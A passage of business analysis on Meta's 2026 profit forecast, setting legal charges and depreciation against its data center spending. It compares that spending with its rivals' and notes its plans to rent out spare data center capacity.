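Meta said in January that it expected its 2026 operating income to exceed the previous year's $83.3 billion despite the spending. In the first nine months, it earned $54.6 billion after about $12 billion in legal charges. To reach the previous year's total, it would need another $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter. Without the legal charges, it would have needed about $16 billion, less than it earned in either of the first two quarters. So far, legal charges have put the forecast at greater risk than data center spending has. But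 most of the cost of the data centers has not yet reduced profits, because it will be recorded as depreciation over the coming years.

Meta's rivals were also spending heavily, which is missing from the claim that Meta's money failed to buy capability. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, cited by Gerut, expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Analysts expected Meta's spending to rise 94%, to about $140 billion. Meta was therefore only keeping pace with the industry and had little reason to expect money alone to move it from fourth place to first. Cutting its budget while its rivals nearly doubled theirs would probably have left it further behind.

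Meta carries more risk than some of its competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centers to other companies, so they can sell capacity they don't need for their own models. Meta had no such business when it made its plan. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta was building one, and Zuckerberg confirmed this weeks later, according to Wallace. Renting out unused data centers would reduce Meta's losses if a model failed. But Meta took three months longer than planned to open a single API, so it may be some time before a cloud business brings in much money.
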